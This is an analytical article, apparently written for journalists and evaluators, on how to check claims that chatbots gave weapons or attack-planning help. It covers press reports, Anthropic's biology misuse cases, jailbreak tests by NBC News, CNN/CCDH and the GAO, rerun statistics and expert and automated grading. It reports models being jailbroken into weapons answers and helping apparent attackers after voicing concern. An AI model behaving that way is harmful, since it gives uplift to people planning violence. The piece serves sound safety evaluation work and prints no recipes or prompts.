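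The evidence about the answers is weaker. The Journal learned of the experts' verdict on their accuracy from "people familiar with the matter", so readers have an anonymous account of what unnamed experts thought. CybersecAsia reports that hundreds of people asked and that ChatGPT "had provided detailed, workable answers", which sounds as though everyone got one, but only some did. The OECD's automated summary goes further and states that chatbots "have been found to provide" accurate instructions, but it doesn't identify who found this.

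The retellings also disagree about the order of events in the most alarming exchange, in which a user asked how to make ricin and talked about killing their parents. In Digi.no's account, the user mentioned the parents after ChatGPT had given the instructions. In South Korea, 김 (2026), in *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, opens with the threat and then describes the request and the answer, which suggests that the user had announced the plan first. Explaining how to make a poison is a serious failure in either case, but it is worse if the model did so after such a clear warning. A short excerpt of the transcript, with the chemistry removed, would show which order is correct.

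OpenAI's decision not to tell the authorities is poor evidence of whether the model's answers were dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company contacts the police when a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That test concerns what the user is likely to do, so an accurate recipe given to someone who was only curious would not meet it, while a credible threat might meet it even if the model had refused to help. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the Journal has reported that OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year, so most worrying conversations probably never produce a police record.

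No outsider can check the Journal's central findings without access to OpenAI's logs. OpenAI could give an outside biologist a random sample of the flagged conversations, with names removed, and publish how many the model refused, how many it answered, and how many of the answers were correct. The public would learn more from these counts than from another anonymous employee's quotation, and OpenAI would not have to publish anything dangerous.

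### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more detailed. It describes five cases in which people in regions where Claude was not available used it for biological research that could also support weapons work.

| Subject | What the users wanted | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for work on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit the project's research papers and similar material |
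| Bird flu | Help over several weeks with experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Two older, weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A grant application on genes that disable the body's defences | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom toxins and software for improving them, mainly to develop medicines | Claude helped, largely unimpeded |
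| Bacterial and viral proteins | Redesigned toxins, and progress reports that kept their identities vague | Claude helped, largely unimpeded |

The cases are milder than the word "misuse" suggests when measured against the five assertions. The classifier worked on the chikungunya application. In the last three cases, no safeguard failed in the narrow sense, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to block research of this kind. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. It judged the uplift in the bird flu case to be limited and mostly clerical.

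Anthropic chose the cases in the report and describes them as the most notable it has found, not typical ones. It gives some idea of what it left out. A search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company withheld the names of the laboratories, the countries and some of the biological details, saying that the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if identified. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders can't find the grant applications and compare them with Anthropic's description. According to WDBO, the full report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, though Anthropic selected those too.

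Anthropic also wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Press coverage was less cautious. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Weber had reviewed the report before its release, so his opinion carries more weight than an outsider's. But reviewing a report is different from reviewing the logs behind it, and the published cases do not establish that any of these scientists was making a weapon.

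Anthropic's report deserves more trust on what users asked and what Claude answered than on what the users intended. Anthropic can read the requests and answers directly, and admitting that Claude helped in most of the cases is against the company's interests. But it has to infer the users' intentions from their affiliations, evasive behaviour and the subject matter, and readers have only Anthropic's judgement to rely on for those inferences.

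### Police and court exhibits

Police can obtain conversations without the developer's help by opening the chat history on a suspect's phone or computer. This may have happened in the Gujarat ricin case. Inc., citing The Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. If so, the police had more than his statements to interrogators, which makes it more likely that the conversations took place. The report doesn't describe his questions or ChatGPT's answers, so it provides little evidence about uplift.

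When police release a suspect's prompts without the model's replies, the prompts can be good evidence of what the person was planning, which is what the police need to show. They are not evidence that the model helped, because it may have refused every request. A reporter who receives only prompts should ask for the replies, the dates, and the number of conversations the police left out.

Lawsuits give the public a somewhat better chance of seeing the whole exchange. The person suing chooses what to quote in the complaint, and those quotations are allegations until someone tests them. But the developer may have its own copy and a strong reason to point out misleading cuts. In US federal courts, a party that offers a transcript as evidence has to support its claim that the transcript is genuine. If it offers only an extract, the other side can require it to include any other part needed for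 fairness. A judge may still seal the full transcript, in which case the public sees less than the parties do.

Anyone reading a complaint should also read the developer's reply. If the developer has the log and disputes only the context, the quoted words are probably real.

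## Repeating the request

An investigator who knows roughly what the claimant typed can send the same request, or an equivalent one, and see whether the model gives the same answer. This is often the only test open to an outsider. But it shows how the model responds to the tester now, not how it responded to the claimant earlier, so a true claim can fail to reproduce and the model can give the alleged answer even if the claim is false.

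### Why a rerun can mislead

A rerun can fail by chance alone, especially in a long conversation, where each reply affects the next. Suppose a dangerous answer came only after three earlier replies, each of a kind the model gives half the time. A tester who typed the claimant's messages word for word would get all three in one conversation out of eight, on average.

The developer may also have fixed the gap in the model's safeguards without announcing it. Publicity makes a quick fix more likely, so the results behind the best-known claims can be the hardest to reproduce. Even without a deliberate fix, a model's refusal rate can shift within weeks, as the *BioTIER* retests showed.

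Sometimes the request reaches a different model, as happened when Claude Fable 5 passed biology questions to Opus. Answers can also vary with the tester's subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by NewsGuard, a company that tests how often chatbots repeat false news stories. NewsGuard has given researchers newer false stories and prompts when they wanted to check its findings. Using new prompts also helps test a suspected fix. If the original request now fails but an equivalent one works, the developer may have blocked the wording without removing the weakness.

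A successful rerun shows that the model can give an answer, not that it gave that answer to the claimant, so the doctors' bromide query could not establish what their patient had read. Even a made-up claim can describe an answer the model would have given. A tester can also cause the success by pasting in the claimant's transcript, which may already contain the dangerous information, or by trying many rewordings. If each of 50 rewordings has a 5% chance of working, at least one will work 92% of the time, so a tester who reports only the success tells readers very little about how the model usually responds.

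### What a run of failures can rule out

Let *p* here be the probability that one attempt produces the answer (not, as in the earlier rule for acting, the probability that the claim is true). The probability that *n* attempts all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

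1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on *p* | Chance of missing an answer with *p* = 10% | With *p* = 1% | With *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | practically zero | 5% | 74% |

Suppose an investigator thinks the nerve-agent post is as likely to be true as false, then repeats the request 20 times and gets 20 refusals. Assume for simplicity that the model never gives such an answer if the post is false. If a true post would imply that *p* is 0.1, the probability of 20 refusals is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the investigator's probability that the post is true should fall to 0.12/(0.12 + 1), or about 11%. But if a true post would imply only that *p* is 0.001, the probability of 20 refusals is about 0.98, and the investigator's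 probability stays near 50%.

The second case is plausible even if the model gives the claimed answer only once in a thousand tries. If 100,000 people ask, about 100 will get that answer, and they are the ones with something to post. A rare answer also matters to the developer, because someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

All these figures apply only if the attempts are independent and *p* is the same for each. Attempts in a single chat are not independent, because the model's first refusal becomes part of the text it responds to next. *p* also changes if the developer modifies the model or restricts the account halfway through.

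The problem is worse if the answer depended on something the investigator has not reproduced, such as a saved instruction. Suppose the chance of this is 50% in the first case above, with *p* equal to 0.1 under the right conditions and zero otherwise. After 20 failures, belief in the claim falls only to 36%, and further failures cannot take it below 33%. At that point the investigator would learn more by asking the claimant about their settings than by sending the request again.

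### NBC News's tests of OpenAI's models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes a far more careful check than most public claims receive. The reporters found a jailbreak and tried it on several models with questions the models would normally refuse. They counted the results, sent them to OpenAI, asked an outside researcher to read some of the answers, and did not publish the prompt.

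| Model | How people could use it | Result with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Download | Answered 243 of 250 times (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | Answered 93% of the time |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, as a fallback | Answered 49% of the time |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT, as the main model | Refused 20 of 20 times |

After 20 refusals, GPT-5's true rate of compliance could still be as high as about 14%, so NBC News was right to write only that the model "doesn't appear to be susceptible". The story does not give the number of attempts for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, without which readers cannot tell how precise the percentages for those models are. The questions ranged from making poison to defrauding a bank, so the rates are not specific to weapons.

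NBC wrote that the four weaker models "all consistently agreed to help", and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* repeated the phrase. The phrase describes GPT-5-mini poorly, because that model refused about half the time.

The result for GPT-5-mini mattered because many people who thought they were using GPT-5 were sometimes using the smaller model. ChatGPT switched to it after a free user had sent 10 messages in five hours, or a paying Plus user 160 in three hours. A free user who got a dangerous answer on the eleventh message might honestly report that it came from GPT-5. A sceptic with a new account could then send the request a few times, see only refusals from GPT-5 and call the claim false. If those requests had gone to GPT-5-mini, the probability of ten refusals in a row would have been about 0.1%.

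Testing through the programming interface might not have solved this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document describing the model and its safety tests, lists several models under that name. Developers could directly use the "thinking" model and two smaller versions of it through the interface, while ChatGPT also used faster models called "main" and "main-mini".

NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, asking how to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them refused, though another prompt might have worked. In June 2026, people made similar comparisons by rerunning requests from the Claude Fable 5 dispute on other companies' models.

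The OpenAI models NBC tested all date from 2025, so a refusal from a current ChatGPT model would not cast doubt on what NBC found. Anyone with the same files, prompt and settings could still repeat the test on the two downloadable models, because OpenAI cannot change copies that people already have.

### CNN's test of ten chatbots

Soon afterwards, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a broader test that did not need a jailbreak. The testers posed as two teenagers, Daniel in the United States and Liam in Europe, according to CNN's story of March 11, 2026, as quoted by highplainsdem (2026) in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*. They asked four questions in each conversation. The first suggested a troubled state of mind, the second was about past acts of violence, and the last two were about targets and then weapons.

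Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, in November and December 2025. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help with targets or weapons more than half the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives the rate as 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its responses.

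This result depends on the earlier questions. Much of the help was information, such as the locations of schools and political offices, that a chatbot could reasonably give to most people who ask. The failure was giving it to someone who had just shown signs of planning an attack. In several tests the chatbot expressed concern, suggested mental health support and then provided the information anyway. Someone who reran only the last question might get the same answer without reproducing the failure. These tests are good evidence that safeguards failed, but they don't measure uplift.

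Gizmodo thought the findings seemed limited in "scope and statistical rigor". That criticism applies more to chatbots that helped about half the time than to those that helped almost always or almost never. If each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, helping in all 18 would still imply a true rate above about 85%. But a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 50% would help in ten or more of the 18 about 41% of the time, so it could end up in the "more than half" group by chance.

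The changes the companies say they have made would complicate any attempt to repeat the test. Meta told CNN that it had put in place a "fix", Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, according to MobileSyrup. If these changes worked, a rerun would produce more refusals even if CNN's results were accurate. To check the companies' statements, a tester would need to repeat the whole four-question conversation many times and compare the new refusal rate with the old one.

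### The Government Accountability Office's test

In the spring of 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested newer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, an attack with a homemade bomb or one on the electrical grid. Using well-known jailbreak techniques, they got what the GAO called "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" from all four within 12 hours. They checked the instructions through their own research and surveillance, and consulted a bomb squad commander.

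The GAO ran the test once on each chatbot. By the same reasoning as before, one success in one run shows only that the success rate is probably above 5%. If all four chatbots had the same rate, four successes in four runs would show that the rate is probably above about 47%. These are rates for a skilled team with up to 12 hours, so they can't be compared with NBC's rates for single requests. Still, the result is strong evidence that in early 2026 a determined tester could get past the safeguards of several leading chatbots.

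Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the GAO removed the detailed results and the model information from its public report. It shared its findings with the companies that asked for them. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

### Running the test safely

Anyone who wants to check a claim should first consider whether someone else should do it. The developer is usually the best choice, because it may still have the old version of the model and can run the exact request on it, even if the public version has since been fixed without an announcement. Government testing institutes and security companies experienced in such work are the next best choice. A newsroom can do it with a lawyer and a specialist in the subject. Members of the public should send what they have to the developer and not run tests themselves, because they could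 lose their accounts and may break the law. In the United Kingdom, for example, it is a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

The tester should get the developer's written permission, covering the accounts, models, subjects and dates of the test. A general invitation to report flaws may not be enough. OpenAI had issued one before NBC News sent in its findings, but also told the network that it might ban users who repeatedly ask questions that seem designed to cause harm. Journalists should read the conditions, because a confidentiality agreement like David Relman's could prevent them from naming the model. If they decide to test without permission, an editor and a lawyer should approve the plan in writing.

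Most tests do not require a dangerous answer. The tester can check a jailbreak with a stand-in, a question that the model normally refuses but whose answer is harmless. Questions that a safeguard blocks by mistake are ideal. The tester should first ask the question several times without the jailbreak to confirm that the model refuses it. Success with a stand-in shows that the jailbreak can defeat a safeguard, but not that it would have worked on the original subject, since developers often protect some subjects more heavily than others. Only the developer or an authorised laboratory should test the real request.

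If the claim involves no jailbreak, a stand-in request is less useful, because the question is whether the model answers that particular request. An authorised tester can send the actual request and limit the reply to a few dozen words. That is often enough to distinguish a refusal from the start of an answer, and it leaves less dangerous text to store. However, the tester can mistake an opening like "I can help with that, but" for compliance, and will miss a filter that acts later in the reply.

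Before starting, the tester should record the product, model version, account type, location, language and saved instructions, and keep them fixed. The tester should begin each attempt in a new chat, with memory off unless the claimant had it on. If the product can switch models after a certain number of messages, the tester should stay below that number or record which model answered.

The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a success and record every attempt, including refusals, partial answers and error messages. If two people score the answers separately, without knowing which model or prompt produced them, readers can have more confidence in the count.

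The number of attempts should depend on how rare an answer the tester wants to rule out. Ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. If the only question is whether the model can ever give the answer, the tester can stop at the first success and report how many attempts it took. A tester who wants to estimate the rate should complete the planned number even after a success, because stopping at an early success makes the rate look higher than it is. The plan should also require the tester to stop at once if a reply contains something unexpectedly dangerous.

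The tester should keep the prompts and replies in encrypted storage, off shared drives and ordinary email, with access for two or three named people and a date for deleting them. By publishing a cryptographic hash of the files at the start, the tester can later prove that nobody has changed them, without revealing what they contain. The developer should receive a full copy through a secure channel. Other readers need only the model, dates, settings and complete count.

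## Expert judgement of the answer

A rerun can show that a model gives a particular answer, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the answer is right. Most people who post or share an alarming answer don't know the subject.

A wrong protocol from a chatbot looks like a correct one, with numbered steps, quantities and technical terms. The error that makes it fail may be a wrong concentration, two steps in the wrong order, or a missing step. A layperson can't notice a missing step without knowing that it belongs there. Details that frighten a general reader, such as the name of a notorious pathogen or an estimate of deaths, have little bearing on whether the instructions would work.

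Errors are harder to find in a long answer. If a procedure has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an expert who checks three of them will probably find nothing wrong. Yet the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

### The New York Times transcripts

For an April 2026 investigation, The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations, mainly from scientists who test models for AI companies, and showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, according to the text in The Star. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Dance reports that in these chats ChatGPT discussed spreading material from a weather balloon, Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the damage they could do, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin based on a cancer drug.

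Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the chats about logistics, including the balloon one, could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it at all, but he worried about experienced people using AI. It is unclear from the article whether Palacios was one of the seven or had read the transcripts.

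A scientist in the Midwest, who feared professional reprisals and requested anonymity, asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool, which searches the web and writes long reports, produced 8,000 words. The scientist said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied that the chats lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. OpenAI added that the balloon chat did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm." In that chat, ChatGPT had first declined to model the spread of biological material because the result would be too easy to misuse, but had then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding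 text and what a person would need to act. Google said its own biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats and found them harmless, partly because the information was already public. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol, so it evidently thought that request worth blocking regardless of the answer's quality.

This is better evidence than one tester's opinion, but it isn't a measurement. The scientists chose which conversations to share, so the panel presumably never read the ones Esvelt held back. He often asked questions as himself, a scientist exploring virology, and a novice might not have known what to ask next. The article gives no count of how many of the seven found a given answer accurate.

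### Why the verdicts differ

NBC News had reached a seemingly more reassuring conclusion six months earlier. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons from oss-120b, one of the downloadable OpenAI models the network had jailbroken. Individual steps often appeared correct, and some were technically advanced. But they seemed to come from different sources, and Batalis thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

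The table compares that verdict with those in the Times.

| Expert | Subject of the verdict | Question it answers | User in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanke | Strategies for spreading infection | Are the ideas creative and realistic? | Not stated |
| Kuhn | Chats about logistics | Would they help with planning? | Skilled biologist |
| Palacios | Making a virus | Could this person do the whole job? | Amateur |
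| Midwestern scientist | The 8,000-word protocol | Would it help despite its errors? | Someone with malicious intent |
| Batalis | Ten answers from one model | Would the steps work together? | Not stated |

No two of them answered the same question, and all five could be right. Take the 20-step procedure again. An amateur who follows it to the letter has at best a 12% chance of success, which fits both Batalis's verdict and Palacios's. A skilled biologist who spots and repairs four out of five errors reduces the chance of failure at each step from 10% to 2%. The chance of getting through all 20 steps is then about 67%, so a text that is "unlikely to work" as written could still be useful to the person Kuhn had in mind. (The 67% is not a measure of uplift, because the biologist might have done nearly as well without the chatbot.)

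Kuhn's concern applies even if the protocol is flawed. He said that experienced actors often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, and someone stuck on that problem may benefit from a rough idea. After testing OpenAI models in 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind *BioTIER*, similarly concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

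Experts also differ in whether they judge individual steps or the whole procedure. The Times cites a study in which ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. This is compatible with Batalis's verdict, because a model can answer hard questions individually and still fail to combine the answers into a procedure. Judging only the whole procedure can also mislead. Walsh (2024) criticised a scoring method under which a participant who made one early mistake but got everything else right scored about the same as one who got nothing right.

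The companies' main reply is also compatible with the Midwestern scientist's view, because an answer can help a person without being enough on its own. But two disagreements look real. OpenAI said the balloon chat gave no meaningful help, while Kuhn thought it could help a skilled biologist. Esvelt said a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin, meant to sterilise rodents, for use on people, but Sanderford disagreed. Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. A toxicologist with no ties to Esvelt or Anthropic could at least say whether the chemistry was plausible.

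Batalis assessed ten answers from a model released in 2025. Even if all ten were unworkable and NBC had picked them at random, up to about 26% of that model's answers to such questions could still have been workable, by the same calculation used for failed reruns. Her assessment is also weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Organising a better reading

A newsroom or evaluator should have several experts assess the answer independently. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 50 answers on how actionable they were. The specialists largely agreed, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But one consistently gave lower scores, averaging 36 out of 100 while the others averaged 44 and 46, so a reporter who consulted only that specialist would have written a less alarming story.

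Together, the readers should also have expertise in every step of the process. A virologist can check how to grow a virus but may know little about how particles spread through air.

Jin and colleagues removed the model's name from each answer, which every evaluator should do. A reader who has consulted for the developer might judge its model leniently, and one who has warned about chatbots for years might look harder for danger. The evaluator should also hide the claimant's name and the other readers' opinions from each reader.

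The evaluator can mix harmless answers in with the suspect ones to measure how often the readers wrongly flag an answer as dangerous. A good control might describe similar techniques applied to a harmless microbe, in the same format. Suppose the readers flag 80% of dangerous answers. If they also flag 60% of the harmless ones, a flag raises the probability that an answer is dangerous from 50% to only 57%. If they flag 10% of the harmless ones, it raises the probability to 89%. The evaluator can also insert errors into some of the harmless protocols to test whether the readers catch them.

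*BioTIER* provides a model for choosing the controls. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review and win consensus approval. The specialists sorted the questions into three groups:

- 249 on the most dangerous subjects, which a model should refuse to discuss with ordinary users
- 149 on research with both good and bad uses, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists
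- 144 harmless ones, which a model should always answer

Many of the harmless questions are about subjects close to those of the dangerous questions, such as virology and biosafety, so a reader or model that reacts to alarming words will misjudge them. *BioTIER* does not yet grade answers, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists answer quality among its planned additions.

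Readers need a written rubric that lists what to score in an answer and what each score means. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple starting point by sorting answers into refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. Batalis's ten answers would probably count as incorrect, a category that includes instructions that are not feasible in practice. The 8,000-word protocol is harder to place because the scientist thought it was partly wrong but useful. A better rubric would therefore have separate scores for the accuracy of each step, for completeness and for order. Readers should also estimate how much skill a person would need to repair the errors, and judge originality separately so that an ingenious idea does not raise the score for accuracy.

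The evaluator should then report how far the readers agreed, allowing for chance. If two readers each call 90% of the answers harmless, they will agree about 82% of the time even if they label answers at random. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two readers agree on 84% of the answers, κ is only about 0.11 (0.02/0.18). Jin and colleagues' specialists scored 0.68 on a similar measure when they sorted answers into three classes.

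Finally, the experts need permission to see the material as well as the knowledge to judge it. A newsroom should not email a possible weapons protocol to seven people, and some material may be suitable only for government specialists with security clearance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, and part of it would also suit newspapers. In that part, the published report describes the graders, their method and how far they agreed, while an independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives the sensitive details and supplies a statement for publication. Readers of the report would then not have to rely only on the word of the people who made the claim.

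### Automated grading

Having experts read thousands of answers is too slow and expensive, so researchers usually grade jailbreak tests with a program. For years, many of these programs counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this can be badly misleading. One published jailbreak had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and the paper describing it included the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried the jailbreak and read the full answers, they found that most were vacuous or incoherent and that none of the bomb answers contained anything a person could use.

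They then paid five people to score 1,361 answers to forbidden questions, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). A program that searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did, on average. Souly and colleagues' own grader used a language model and a rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The automated grader's average score was within about 0.01 of the human average. However, a convincing answer can be wrong, so fluent nonsense could still score well. Anyone with internet access could also answer the questions well in under an hour, which makes the answers much easier to grade than a virology protocol.

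Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This loss has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found that a small Claude model lost 33% of its performance on average, while the strongest Claude model in the study lost under 8%. A developer can therefore no longer assume that a jailbroken model's answer is useless.

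Graders have improved too, but unevenly. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on 330 answers that were not refusals. Human readers had judged only 73, or 22%, to be real successes. The best grader, which splits a request into parts and scores each one, matched the human judgements 95% of the time. A grader that gives a single overall verdict matched them 85.5% of the time, compared with 78% for labelling every answer a failure. About a third of the answers that this grader labelled successes were not. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used grader based on GPT-4 overstated success by 27% on average.

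A jailbreak's success rate means little without a definition of success. NBC's rates, for example, measure how often the models answered, whether or not the answers would have worked.

Automated graders are better at recognising whether a reply contains an answer than at judging whether a person could act on it. *BioTIER* has three models vote on whether a reply contains what the user asked for, and they agree about 96% of the time. Jin and colleagues' automated judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as the specialists did, but rated them 18 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Its scores for how well models had resisted pressure to give dangerous help were 24 points too high. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that automated judges often agreed on how to label requests involving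 operational misuse, but mainly because one label was so common. Their agreement beyond chance was generally low.

Laboratory instructions are also difficult to grade. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a grader for them at RAND, a US research organisation, and describe it in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They list the sequence of steps among the problems they still have to solve in designing rubrics, and say that the grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study. A grader that checks for correct steps but not whether they fit together could give high marks to the answers Batalis thought would fail.

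A developer with thousands of flagged conversations can still use an automated grader to decide which ones a specialist reads first. The specialist should also read a random sample of the low-scoring ones, because otherwise nobody will find out what the grader missed.

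## Comparison with other sources of the same help

An expert who confirms that a chatbot's answer would work has not shown uplift, meaning help beyond what other sources provide. Developers often reply that the information was already public, as OpenAI did about the Gujarat ricin case and Google did about Kevin Esvelt's Gemini chats. Some outsiders agree, including Stef Batalis, who told NBC News that scientific papers describe their methods in detail so that others can repeat the work, and that anyone who searches Google will find the same information the chatbot gives.

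### The "already public" argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. The information is findable, meaning that some public source contains it.
2. This user could have found it.
3. Finding it was the obstacle, so the user needed no other kind of help.
4. The model added nothing by selecting, correcting or explaining the information.

If all four are true, the answer gave no uplift. The companies' statements to The New York Times asserted only the first.

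The existence of a public source is the easiest part to check, since the company can show the source to a journalist in private. But OpenAI's statement described what the doctor in Gujarat had sought, not what ChatGPT gave him. The argument that the same help is available elsewhere is also weaker when the answer is new, as Esvelt said of the toxin Claude designed. The best reply is that the underlying ideas were public and a chemist could have combined them, but the company then has to show that combining them was easy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of downloadable models, describes a more direct check. The models' developers examined weapons recipes from versions with the refusals removed and found nothing in them beyond what is on the web. The check did not cover biological or nuclear weapons.

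Even if another source exists, this user might never have found it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to the open web got only about 5% of difficult biology problems right. A company could fairly answer that a poison recipe is easier to find than the solution to a virology problem, and that a determined attacker, like the Gujarat doctor with his reported 15 years of research, will search for longer than a paid volunteer.

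Finding the information may not have been the obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gives a possible example from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. Its lead scientist, a virologist with a PhD, may not have appreciated the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Any textbook explains that difference, but he would have had to know he was confused to look it up. Sceptics quoted by The Star say the obstacle is the years of hands-on practice it takes to make a virus. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the instructions are public. They argue against uplift instead on the grounds that a chatbot can't supply practice either, which laboratory trials can test.

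The premise that the model adds nothing is usually the weakest. A search engine returns pages, while a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt them to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about. David Relman found that last ability the most disturbing part of his test. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio compared chatbots to a personal tutor with infinite patience. The best counterargument is that a chatbot also adds mistakes, which a beginner can't spot, but this was strong in 2025 and is weaker now. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) stated that the company's own evaluations show advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows". The company was describing legitimate research, but much of the same help would be useful to an attacker.

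### Search engines and rival models

An investigator can compare the chatbot's answer with a web search, with the answers of weaker or rival models, or with what people achieve without the model. The first two comparisons take hours or days, while the third requires running a trial.

Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a chatbot. For a fair comparison, the person searching the internet should know about as much as the user did. If a company biologist finds the information in five minutes, that doesn't show that a user with less training could. The searcher should also start from the user's goal rather than the chatbot's answer, because the answer contains technical terms that make the search easier. Finally, the searcher has to switch off the AI summaries that search engines now display, or the test will compare one model with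 another.

Comparing models means sending the same request to an older model or a competitor's, as people did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. If a free, downloadable model gives an equally good answer, blocking the first model prevents little harm, and *H* in the rule for acting early is small. The safeguard may still have failed. Competing models that will answer are not hard to find. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives *BioTIER* results for 13 downloadable models, ten of which refused less than 36% of the questions they should have refused.

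Reflection AI also compared two models in a trial with 20 novices who had no scientific education. Ten used its own model, Beam, and the other ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus that had caused a past pandemic, using only the model they were given. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 novices scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

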